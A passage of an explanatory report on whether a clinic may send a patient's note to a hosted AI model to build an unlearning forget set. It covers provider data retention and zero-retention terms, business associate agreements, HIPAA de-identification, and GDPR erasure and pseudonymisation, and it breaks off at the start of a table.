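Buying a model through a cloud company can change who holds the data. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data for the customer under Amazon's terms. On Claude Platform on AWS, another way to use Claude through Amazon, Anthropic processes the data under its own terms. The clinic therefore can't tell which company would store Dunmore's note unless it knows which of these services it uses.

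Anthropic also processes the data when customers use Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure under its own terms, so a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement with OpenAI does not apply there. The clinic would need Microsoft's approval for any exemption from storage or human review. In 2023, PhysioNet advised opting out of human review on Azure, so that exemption may not be automatic.

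Google and Anthropic describe the handling of stored data differently for Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud. Google Cloud requires customers to let it share stored prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic says retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic inspects the data there, but the clinic should ask for a written explanation before it sends a patient's note.

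### Zero data retention in practice

OpenAI offers two data retention options, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention (ZDR), and must approve each customer individually for either one. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but lets features such as the Responses API store it. ZDR also keeps content out of the logs, and it turns off storage in the two main text interfaces. Under either option, OpenAI still keeps images for manual review if its classifier flags them as possible child sexual abuse material.

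ZDR also doesn't cover every feature. Batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests as one job, is an obvious way to generate a large forget set, but OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude it from ZDR. OpenAI keeps the job's data until the customer deletes them, and Anthropic keeps them for 29 days. Anthropic warns customers with its older form of ZDR not to rely on the API to block excluded features, so an engineer might use one without noticing. Testing a prompt in Anthropic's web console also falls outside ZDR.

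Even when zero data retention (ZDR) covers a request, Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results and may keep flagged content for up to two years. Google's version of ZDR requires the customer to avoid certain features. For example, a Google Cloud customer who lets Gemini consult Google Search can't prevent Google from storing the resulting queries for up to three days.

The most capable models were the hardest to use with ZDR in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even from customers who already had ZDR. Its reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across related prompts in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff learn the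 type of risk but do not see the text. By 6 November, OpenAI listed this as an option for approved customers.

Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys, and receive the alerts themselves. They then need staff to review those alerts, as Help Net Security notes in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible customers had temporary access to zero data retention with Fable until the system was ready.

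Both systems keep the prompts away from the provider's employees, but the customer's own cloud account still stores them. If the clinic used either system to generate questions about Dunmore, it would create a new copy of her note in its account and would have to delete that copy too.

OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models after notifying them in writing. It may then store their prompts in encrypted logs that staff read only if the law requires it. Alternatively, it may retain flagged content and let employees review it if OpenAI considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The clinic therefore has to check its ZDR status for each model before it sends anything.

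### What a business associate agreement covers

A business associate agreement (BAA) is the contract that US health privacy law requires before an outside company handles patient records for a clinic. A provider that signs one may still store data.

OpenAI's BAA for the API requires what the company now calls Modified Retention. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) described this condition as either ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring. For customers who meet it, *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists ordinary text requests, batch jobs, uploaded files and fine-tuning among the eligible uses, even if OpenAI retains the data. A clinic could therefore send Dunmore's note in a batch job under the BAA, although ZDR would not apply to that job. The BAA covers web search only in offline mode and under a ZDR account.

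Anthropic's BAA covers fewer features. As of 3 December 2026, it includes ordinary requests, prompt caching and structured outputs, which make the model answer in a fixed format. It excludes batch jobs, uploaded files and code execution, and HIPAA-ready accounts can't use them. Anthropic caches the definition of a structured output's format separately, without the protections it gives to patient data. If an engineer listed "Carol Dunmore" as a permitted value in that definition, her name would not have those protections.

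Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* describes two main ways for API customers to handle patient records. A HIPAA-ready account can use Fable, but with standard retention. An ordinary API account with zero data retention (ZDR) and a BAA normally can't use Fable, but Anthropic does not store the prompts after answering, apart from the usual exceptions. The second is safer for rewording a list of facts, and an older Claude model should be good enough for that task. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may remove the need to choose, but the clinic should confirm that its BAA covers it.

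A small clinic may be able to get these terms without a large contract. OpenAI lets eligible API customers accept a standard BAA online if they have an established history of API use. Eligible organisations can do the same in Anthropic's console. OpenAI offers no BAA for ChatGPT Business, so a paid workplace subscription does not guarantee one.

On the large cloud platforms, the BAA usually has to come from the company that processes the data. Anthropic covers Claude in Microsoft Foundry if the customer has a BAA with Anthropic and the right settings on its Azure subscription. It refers customers who use Claude through Bedrock or the Google-managed version to Amazon or Google. A clinic that uses OpenAI's models through Azure would need to check which services Microsoft's BAA covers.

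### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court order overrides a provider's promise to delete data. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the company to keep conversations that might be evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

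The order affected ordinary API customers and users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers who used ZDR. OpenAI had no stored content to preserve for those API customers, which is a practical advantage of ZDR over a promise to delete data after 30 days.

If the clinic had generated questions about Dunmore through an ordinary API account that summer, OpenAI would have had to keep the outputs, which would have contained her diagnosis and treatment. Neither Dunmore nor the clinic could have had the outputs deleted, although the lawsuit involved neither of them.

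On 9 October 2025, the court ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside. In November, Judge Wang ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026. The sample came from consumer accounts and contained no API data.

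### Breaches and changing terms

Stored prompts can also leak. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. The incident is relevant to anyone who plans to copy the *ReLearn* pipeline with DeepSeek's hosted model.

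Subcontractors are another source of leaks. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data about its API customers from Mixpanel, a company it used for web analytics. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts or answers. ZDR would not have prevented this, because it covers the content of requests, not account details.

Terms can also become less protective. In September 2025, Google Cloud kept flagged prompts for up to 30 days, but by 23 November 2026 the limit was 90 days. A clinic that approved the service in 2025 and never checked again would be relying on the wrong figure. Clinics should save a dated copy of the terms and compare it with the current version before generating each new forget set.

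### Hardware-protected inference

All these arrangements rely on the provider to keep its promises. Confidential inference would replace part of that trust with a technical guarantee. The model runs in a protected area of the hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory, so the machine's operators cannot simply read the prompt. Before the clinic's software sends anything, it requests a signed report of the program running in that protected area, which is called remote attestation. If the report does not match a version the clinic trusts, the software does not send the note.

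This differs from letting customers hold the encryption keys to stored data. Those keys protect saved copies, but an ordinary server still has to process the prompt in readable form. They also may not protect every saved copy. Google Cloud, for example, does not use customers' keys for its abuse-monitoring logs.

Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can provide stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also calls the subject "an open area of exploration" and lists software updates and incident handling among the difficulties. Ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) from OpenAI or Anthropic does not include these stronger guarantees, so a clinic should not assume that a frontier model's API provides them.

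The clinic could rent a cloud machine with the necessary hardware and run an open-weight model on it. It would still have to trust the chip maker and check that the approved program does not save or forward the prompts. In October 2025, researchers also demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors using equipment that costs less than $1,000.

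## When US health privacy law permits the call

A provider's contract can limit what happens to Carol Dunmore's note, but the Westmere Clinic also needs a legal basis for sending it. The main US law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). Most predate large language models, so applying them to an API call takes some interpretation.

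### Who sends the prompt

HIPAA applies to "covered entities", which the online federal regulations (eCFR) define as health plans, healthcare clearinghouses (which convert billing data between formats) and healthcare providers that carry out certain transactions electronically, such as insurance claims. Westmere is covered if it bills insurers electronically. A clinic that takes only cash may not be covered.

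HIPAA also applies to business associates, the outside companies that handle patient information on a covered entity's behalf. If Westmere hired a firm to do the unlearning, the firm would be a business associate, and so would the model provider, as the firm's subcontractor. The clinic would need a business associate agreement (BAA) with the firm, and the firm would need one with the provider. The clinic's own BAA with OpenAI may not cover prompts sent from the firm's account.

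### When a name is enough

The rules cover protected health information (PHI), which is information about someone's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. Requests for a textbook chapter on porphyria or for invented patients contain no PHI, but a question that pairs Dunmore's name with her diagnosis clearly contains it.

Whether her name alone is PHI is harder to decide. HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains that a name in a phone book is not PHI, because nothing connects it to health data. A name becomes PHI when it appears with information indicating that the person was treated at a certain clinic. A prompt from Westmere's account that names Dunmore indicates this, so the clinic should treat the prompt as PHI even if it mentions no illness.

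### Sending a note without a BAA

Suppose an engineer pastes Dunmore's note into an API account that has zero data retention but no BAA. The provider's model writes the questions, the provider stores nothing, and none of its employees sees the text. The clinic has still broken the law, because HIPAA defines disclosure to include any transfer of information outside the organisation that holds it. *AI Chatbots and HIPAA*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Hart, explains that sending PHI to a generative AI vendor without a BAA is generally not permitted, whatever the sender's purpose. The clinic and the vendor must sign the BAA before the vendor receives any PHI.

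HHS applies the same rule to cloud companies that process or store electronic PHI. It settled with one covered entity that had put the records of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without a BAA, which was itself a violation.

A provider that handles PHI for a clinic also has duties under HIPAA, because it is a business associate even if nobody has signed a BAA. It may not know what customers put in their prompts, so HIPAA gives it a defence, which does not extend to the clinic, if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known about it. It can do this by complying with the rules, returning the data or, if the customer agrees, destroying them.

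The clinic would then have to decide whether to tell Dunmore. HIPAA presumes that an impermissible disclosure of readable PHI is a breach unless the clinic can demonstrate a low probability of compromise. It has to consider at least four factors:

- how sensitive and identifying the information is
- who received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the clinic has reduced the risk

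Zero data retention would help with the last two. The clinic might reasonably conclude that it did not have to notify Dunmore, but the original disclosure would still be a violation.

### Providers that cannot read the data

HIPAA exempts "conduits", companies that only pass data along, such as internet service providers. National Law Review's *Department of Health and Human Services Issues Guidance on HIPAA* reports that HHS rejected the argument that cloud services qualify. A model provider would have an even weaker claim, because its computers have to process the note to write questions about it.

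Encryption does not remove the need for a BAA either. Bricker's *OCR releases HIPAA guidance on cloud computing services* explains that HHS's cloud guidance covers even companies that store only encrypted PHI and have no key. HHS's reasoning probably extends to confidential inference, in which the hardware keeps the operator from reading the prompt. If Westmere ran an open-weight model on a rented cloud machine with this protection, it would still need a BAA with the cloud company, but it would not need one to run the model on its own computers.

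### What a BAA permits

A BAA permits the provider to receive PHI. The agreement must specify how the provider may use the PHI and require the provider to protect it, report breaches and bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, the provider must return or destroy the PHI if feasible.

But the clinic can't use a BAA to authorise something it could not lawfully do itself. Groom Law Group's *Reproductive Health Care New HIPAA Restrictions Compliance Checklist* (2024) summarises the general rule that a covered entity may use or disclose PHI without the patient's authorisation only for treatment, payment, healthcare operations or a purpose covered by a specific exception. The clinic therefore needs a permitted purpose as well as a contract. It needs that purpose even if the generator runs locally, because HIPAA regulates uses inside the clinic as well as disclosures.

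### Whether unlearning counts as healthcare operations

"Healthcare operations" is the obvious category for writing a forget set, because the work does not treat Dunmore or pay for her care. The Code of Federal Regulations defines the category as a list of activities, including quality improvement, compliance programmes, resolving internal grievances and general administration. These activities count only to the extent that they relate to the organisation's work as a healthcare provider or health plan.

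Unlearning is not on the list, but the clinic has a good argument that it qualifies. If doctors use the model to summarise notes, maintaining it is part of running the clinic, and so is responding to a patient's complaint about it. The argument is weaker if the clinic built the model to sell to other hospitals, because unlearning would then serve a software business. It is also weaker if the clinic had no right to train on the notes. Removing them might then be part of the clinic's duty to limit the harm, but that duty would not clearly justify sending the notes to another company.

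HIPAA sets separate conditions for research, which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. If Westmere's engineers compared hosted and local forget sets on real notes to publish the results, they would normally need authorisation from the patients or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. They could avoid this requirement by using notes about invented patients.

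Dunmore could also authorise the disclosure herself. Her authorisation would have to describe the information and name the recipient and the purpose, and she could later revoke it. The clinic would probably still need a BAA, because the provider would be working on the clinic's behalf. The clinic would also be asking a patient who wants her data erased to approve sending them to another company, so it should at least explain that a local model could do the work.

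If the clinic relies on healthcare operations instead, Dunmore may never learn about the call. Patients can request a list of certain disclosures of their PHI, but the clinic can leave out disclosures made for healthcare operations.

### No general right to erasure

HIPAA does not give Dunmore a right to have accurate records deleted. She can see her record and request a correction or the list of disclosures. The clinic can refuse a correction if the record is accurate and complete, and even an accepted correction normally adds to the record instead of erasing the original.

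The duty to unlearn therefore usually comes from somewhere else, such as a promise in the clinic's privacy policy, a contract, a court order or another country's law. The source of the duty affects how much the clinic must remove. A promise to stop using Dunmore's notes for AI might require the clinic to delete the training copy and unlearn the notes, but not to delete her medical record, which it usually has to keep.

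Recent amendments to the privacy rules do not appear to change this, since the main changes Pennic (2026) describes in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* concern access and sharing. HHS published the amendments on 19 November 2026, and they take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Pennic reports that covered entities then have 180 days to comply. They will have to answer access requests within 15 days instead of 30, and will get extra time to amend qualifying BAAs.

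### The minimum-necessary rule

Even with a BAA and a permitted purpose, the clinic must make reasonable efforts to send only the minimum PHI necessary. There are exceptions, including disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment and those the patient has authorised, but the rule still applies to disclosures for healthcare operations. The clinic may not disclose an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify doing so.

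How much patient information the clinic needs to disclose depends on the step. A generator needs only the question about Dunmore's diagnosis to reword it. Extraction requires the whole note, so the clinic can comply more easily by doing that step locally. Filtering and writing a retain set would be the hardest steps to justify, because in both the clinic would send other patients' notes to the provider.

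The clinic should assess all the data it sends for the job together, not each prompt separately. For routine disclosures, HIPAA allows standard procedures instead of individual reviews, so the clinic's privacy officer could approve a fixed prompt template and a list of permitted fields.

HIPAA probably still permits the hosted call when a local model works equally well. It allows clinics to hire contractors, and its minimum necessary rule mainly limits how much information they receive. A strict reading of that rule would forbid the call, since no disclosure would be necessary. Even under the looser reading, a clinic will find the disclosure hard to defend if its own tests with invented patients show no benefit from the hosted model.

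The 2026 HIPAA amendments are unlikely to help. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) predicted that they might include a new exception for disclosures involving health plans for care coordination and case management, but writing a forget set is neither of these.

### De-identification by Safe Harbor

The clinic can avoid most of these requirements by de-identifying the text before sending it, because properly de-identified information is no longer PHI. HIPAA provides two ways to do this. Under Safe Harbor, the clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient and to the patient's relatives, household members and employers:

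1. Names
2. Places smaller than a state, including towns and most ZIP codes (the first three digits may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people)
3. Dates related to the person, except the year, and exact ages over 89
4. Telephone numbers
5. Fax numbers
6. Email addresses
7. Social security numbers
8. Medical record numbers
9. Health plan numbers
10. Account numbers
11. Certificate and licence numbers
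12. Vehicle identifiers, including number plates
13. Device identifiers and serial numbers
14. Web addresses
15. IP addresses
16. Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints
17. Full-face photographs and similar images
18. Any other unique number, characteristic or code

Dunmore's age can stay because she is 58, but 3 March 2025 has to become 2025. Dr Stubbs's name is not on the list, since he is neither her relative nor her employer, but keeping it would make her easier to identify. HHS applies the same standard to free text as to structured fields, so removing Dunmore's name from the top of the note is not enough if it appears again in the fourth paragraph. Software can miss such mentions.

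The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify her. HHS interprets this narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge. In one of its examples of actual knowledge, the record gives the patient's occupation as former president of a particular state university. Knowing that researchers have re-identified patients in other datasets does not count. If a local newspaper had reported Dunmore's porphyria, the clinic would probably fail this test. Otherwise, a note that still mentions a 58-year-old woman with a rare disease could satisfy Safe Harbor even if her neighbours would recognise her.

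HIPAA also allows the clinic to replace her name with a code and restore the name later. The code must not be derived from her details, so "CD58" would not qualify, and the clinic must not disclose how to reverse it. A hosted model could then write questions about "Patient 7", and the clinic could replace the code with "Carol Dunmore" on its own computers.

### Expert Determination

The other route is Expert Determination. Someone with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge must conclude that the risk of the anticipated recipient identifying the patient is "very small", and document the methods and results. HHS sets no numerical limit for that risk. It also does not require the expert to have a particular degree, so an employee of the clinic could fill the role.

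This route is more flexible because the expert can allow details that Safe Harbor forbids, such as the month of an admission. It can also be stricter, because the expert has to consider other information reasonably available to the provider. The provider would know that the prompts came from Westmere's account and might receive many of them. For a rare disease, the expert might replace "acute intermittent porphyria" with "a rare metabolic disorder". That would protect Dunmore better, but it would remove the fact the model is supposed to forget.

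Whichever route the clinic chooses, it must finish de-identifying the text before sending it to a provider without a BAA. It can't ask that provider's model to remove the names from the original note, because sending the prompt is itself a disclosure. A provider with a BAA may de-identify records for the clinic, and creating de-identified information counts as healthcare operations. The provider may de-identify them for its own purposes only if the BAA allows it.

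### Limited data sets

A limited data set keeps more detail than Safe Harbor allows. The clinic removes names, street addresses, contact details, record numbers and other direct identifiers, but may keep towns, ZIP codes, ages and full dates. The result is still PHI. The clinic can disclose it only for research, public health or healthcare operations, and only under a data use agreement in which the recipient promises not to identify or contact the patients.

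For healthcare operations, HIPAA allows a data use agreement to replace a business associate agreement (BAA) if the business associate receives only the limited data set. The model provider still has to sign an agreement with the required terms. Standard API terms are unlikely to contain them, so asking for a BAA will usually be easier.

The table shows what each version of Dunmore's note might contain.

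| Version | Example | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original note | "Carol Dunmore, 58, came to the Westmere Clinic on 3 March 2025. Dr Stubbs diagnosed acute intermittent porphyria." | A BAA, a permitted purpose and the minimum-necessary rule |
| Limited data set | "A 58-year-old woman was admitted on 3 March 2025. Her doctor diagnosed acute intermittent porphyria." | A data use agreement, one of the three permitted purposes and the minimum-necessary rule |
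| Safe Harbor | "A 58-year-old woman was admitted in 2025. Her doctor diagnosed acute intermittent porphyria." | None of the 18 identifiers, and no actual knowledge that she is identifiable |
| Expert Determination | "A woman in her fifties was admitted in spring 2025. Her doctor diagnosed a rare metabolic disorder." | A documented finding that the risk is very small |

### Records with stricter protection

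Records from federally assisted programmes that treat substance use disorders need more than a BAA, because the federal rules in 42 CFR Part 2 also protect them. CCSB's *HIPAA Update* (2026) explains that patients can now give a single consent for treatment, payment and healthcare operations. Without consent, a programme can share records with a company that provides services such as data processing only if the company agrees in writing to follow Part 2. If Dunmore had been treated for addiction, the clinic would have to check that its contract with the model provider covered these rules as well as HIPAA. HHS began civil enforcement of Part 2 on 16 February 2026, with penalties aligned with HIPAA's, according to Thomson Reuters' *HHS Issues Updated Model Notices of Privacy Practices* (2026).

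Psychotherapy notes are only the notes that a mental health professional makes about what a patient said in counselling and keeps separate from the main record. They do not include diagnoses, prescriptions or session times. The clinic would normally need the patient's authorisation to use these notes for healthcare operations, so a BAA alone would not permit it to send them to a generator.

State laws can be stricter too, and HIPAA generally leaves them in force. HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026* cites Texas, where HB 300 gives patients more rights and permits fewer disclosures. Texas also defines "covered entity" more broadly than HIPAA does, to include companies that merely come into possession of PHI, so an AI developer outside HIPAA could still have duties in Texas.

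### Security rules and enforcement

HIPAA's Security Rule requires covered entities and business associates to protect electronic PHI and analyse the risks to it. A major update that HHS proposed, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), would require an inventory of technology, including AI tools that interact with electronic PHI, as Bradley's *AI Meets HIPAA Security* explains. Under the proposal, Westmere would have to list its target model, generator and judge if they handled Dunmore's data.

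These changes are not yet law, so the existing rule still applies. In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine reported that HHS had moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it as a long-term action. In November, the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) still gave July 2027 as the earliest date.

Even without the update, HHS penalises organisations that neglect the risk analysis. Physicians Practice (2026) describes a settlement in which a company paid $10,000 and accepted three years of monitoring, partly because it had not done a thorough risk analysis. HHS kept the payment low because of the company's finances. The case did not involve AI, but Physicians Practice argues that organisations should include tools such as ChatGPT in the analysis. For Westmere, that means assessing the hosted generator before the first prompt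 and recording which account, model and features the engineers may use.

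## When European data protection law permits the call

If the Westmere Clinic were in Dublin, the GDPR would apply and would give Carol Dunmore a right to erasure, which HIPAA does not. The clinic would be the controller, which decides why and how to process her data, and the model provider would normally be a processor, which handles the data on the clinic's behalf. Sending, storing and even erasing data all count as processing under the GDPR, so the clinic would have to justify writing a forget set about Dunmore even if it ran the generator on its own computers, and would have to meet further conditions if it used a hosted one.

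### A legal basis and a health-data exception

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing. The most obvious one here is legal obligation, since the clinic has to act on a valid erasure request. A private clinic might also rely on its legitimate interests. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) requires that the clinic pursue a legitimate interest, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the patient's interests not outweigh it. Public hospitals can't use this basis for their official tasks, but they have a similar one for work in the public interest. Every basis except consent requires the processing to be necessary, which is difficult to show for a hosted generator.

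Health data need a second justification. Article 9 prohibits processing them unless one of its exceptions applies, and none mentions erasure requests. The closest exception covers managing healthcare systems and services. It requires a basis in EU or national law, which Irish law provides, and someone bound by professional secrecy to take responsibility for the data. The argument for using this exception resembles the one for "healthcare operations" under HIPAA and is similarly weak if the clinic built the model to sell.

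Dunmore's explicit consent would satisfy both articles. But consent must be freely given, so the clinic can't make her let a provider see her data as a condition of erasing it. The clinic would need another method for patients who refuse, and would then have to explain why it doesn't use that method for everyone.

National law can be stricter. In Germany, section 203 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence for doctors to reveal patients' secrets. Doctors may share what a service provider needs for its work, but they must make sure the provider is under a duty of secrecy.

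### The processor contract and the transfer

Under Article 28, the clinic may use only a provider that offers sufficient guarantees and accepts certain contract terms. The provider must follow the clinic's documented instructions, keep the data secure and get permission before hiring subcontractors. It must also help the clinic answer patients' requests and delete or return the data when the service ends. Zero data retention does not replace this contract, just as it does not replace a BAA.

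The contract covers only what the provider does on the clinic's behalf, but some providers also keep flagged prompts for their own investigations of misuse. A provider that decides for itself to use prompts this way is probably a controller for that use, so the clinic would need a separate legal basis and health-data exception for supplying Dunmore's note. Both would be hard to find, since monitoring for misuse has little to do with managing a clinic.

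Sending the note outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) requires a further legal basis. Using European servers avoids this requirement only if staff and subcontractors elsewhere can't access the data. For US companies, the simplest basis is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the European Commission approved in July 2023. It covers only companies that have joined, so the clinic has to check that the provider is on the official list.

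The framework may not last. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down its two predecessors in 2015 and 2020. On 3 September 2025, the lower General Court rejected French politician Philippe Latombe's challenge to the current framework, and he appealed the following month. The clinic should check the status of that appeal before it sends anything, and include the Commission's standard contractual clauses as a fallback. To use those clauses, it must also assess whether US law would let the provider comply with them.

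### How much the clinic may send

The GDPR's data minimisation principle limits processing to the data the clinic needs for its purpose, much as HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule does. The EDPB's draft recommends that developers consider synthetic data before they collect personal data. The draft covers web scraping, but data minimisation also applies to patient records and is a further reason to test generators and prompts on invented patients.

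Article 35 requires an impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk, and gives large-scale use of health data as an example. Sending one note to a hosted model is not large-scale, but sending every candidate note for filtering probably is, and so is a permanent system for handling deletion requests this way. If the assessment finds a high risk that the clinic can't reduce, the clinic must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing.

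### Whether erasure reaches the weights

Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent, unlawful processing or the controller no longer needing the data. The clinic normally has a month to respond and can extend this by two months. It can usually keep Dunmore's medical record because national law requires it to, but it still has to deal with the training copy and the model.

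Authorities disagree about whether a model contains personal data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) reports that the Hamburg and Danish authorities do not treat a language model's weights as personal data, because the weights record statistical relationships between tokens. On this view, the clinic might satisfy the request by deleting the training notes and blocking answers about Dunmore. It would then have no legal obligation to unlearn anything, so it could not use that obligation to justify sending her note to a generator.

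In December 2024, the EDPB took a stricter position in Opinion 28/2024, where it said that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". To treat a model as anonymous, a developer must show that the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. CNIL's guidance takes a similar approach. Westmere's model would probably fail the EDPB's test because the clinic trained it directly on identifiable notes.

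The clinic can investigate this with a method Staufer proposes. It compares how well the model predicts a true statement about a person with how well it predicts false alternatives. The basic measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the ordinary training loss added up over a sentence. For a person $h$ and a possible value $v$, such as a diagnosis, the score is

$$s(h,v)=\big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(h,v)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde h\in S(h)}\big[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big]$$

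$h_0$ is a generic subject ("this person"), $S(h)$ is a set of similar names, and $\alpha$ weights the adjustment for those names. Suppose the NLL of a sentence about porphyria falls by 6 when Dunmore's name replaces "this person", and by 1 on average when similar names do. With $\alpha=1$, porphyria scores 5. If lupus, asthma and the other alternatives all score lower, the model has probably linked Dunmore to her diagnosis.

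Staufer tested 200 people on 15 models and found that memorisation increased with model size and the person's web presence. Those results reveal little about a private patient whose notes a clinic used for fine-tuning, but the clinic could run the same test on its own computers before and after unlearning.

### Whether unlearning is enough

If the weights do contain Dunmore's data, it is uncertain whether approximate unlearning legally counts as erasing it. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue in *Forget Me Not?* that approximate methods and output filters often lack the precision to fully satisfy the right to erasure. They add that even a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the data may keep traces that affect its answers or help someone identify the person.

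The EDPB's extraction test is easier to apply, and an approximate unlearning method could pass it. But the clinic would have to test the model with reworded, reversed and indirect questions, and with attacks on the weights if it shares the weights.

Hutson and colleagues recommend exact or certified methods for legally significant requests and lighter filters for everyday safety. They regard unlearning as a partial remedy, to be used alongside measures such as data minimisation. For Westmere, the exact method is to repeat the fine-tuning without Dunmore's notes.

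EU lawmakers are considering a concession for cases where erasure is impractical, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. A June draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) would require developers to erase health and other sensitive data that they discover have ended up in a model by accident. If erasure were impossible or required manifestly disproportionate effort, the developer could instead prevent the model from using or disclosing the data. Westmere could not rely on this concession because it trained on patients' notes deliberately.

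### Copying a record in order to erase it

If the clinic uses a hosted generator to carry out Dunmore's erasure request, it copies her data to a company that has never had them. The GDPR doesn't expressly forbid this, and there are serious arguments for and against its legality.

The GDPR counts erasure as a form of processing, which favours the clinic. Most unlearning methods need a forget set, so someone has to work with the facts about Dunmore before the model can forget them. The GDPR also allows controllers to hire processors. Hospitals use outside companies for email and backups, although many could run these services themselves. If the provider deletes the prompts quickly, Dunmore accepts a brief disclosure under contract in return for a model that no longer reveals her diagnosis.

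The objection is that the disclosure isn't necessary. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that processing is necessary for a legitimate interest only if less intrusive means could not reasonably achieve the purpose just as effectively. Westmere may have several less intrusive options, such as repeating the fine-tuning or using a local model to write the questions. The benefit is also doubtful, because published methods have not reliably removed individual patients' information from medical models.

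The comparison with email is the clinic's best reply. Lawyers commonly treat a processor as an extension of the controller, so the controller needs a legal basis for the work but not a separate one for each supplier. On that reading, the clinic has to show that it needs the forget set, not that it needs OpenAI to write it. But data minimisation still limits what each supplier receives, and the clinic must be able to show that it complied. Sending someone's data to a new recipient is also harder to justify when she has just asked for it to be used less.

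No court seems to have ruled on this point. The objection to the hosted call is stronger if a local model does the job equally well, so the GDPR probably restricts the call more than HIPAA does. A clinic has a reasonable defence if its tests with invented patients show that the hosted model's questions produce clearly better forgetting than a local model's.

Article 19 also requires the clinic to tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A processor counts as a recipient, so the clinic must have the provider delete any prompts it still holds. Dunmore can ask who received her data, and in a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that people can normally demand the recipients' names, not just their categories. She could therefore learn that her erasure request led the clinic to send her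 note to an AI company.

### Coded prompts after EDPS v SRB

If the clinic replaces Dunmore's name with "Patient 7" and keeps the key, it has pseudonymised the text. The text remains personal data for the clinic, which can reverse the change. Whether it is also personal data for the provider depends on a test that the Court of Justice clarified on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names, without telling the commenters that Deloitte would receive them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. The General Court annulled that decision.

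The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed, for reasons set out in its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). Coded data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person", because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so whether Deloitte could identify them was irrelevant to that duty. The Court sent the case back to the General Court. The judgment concerns the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that the GDPR's definition is essentially identical.

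A recipient can identify someone if it has means that it or another person is reasonably likely to use. Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation* lists cost, time and available technology among the relevant factors. The table applies this test to some possible prompts, assuming the provider knows they come from Westmere's account.

| Text in the prompt | Personal data for the clinic? | Personal data for the provider? |
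|---|---|---|
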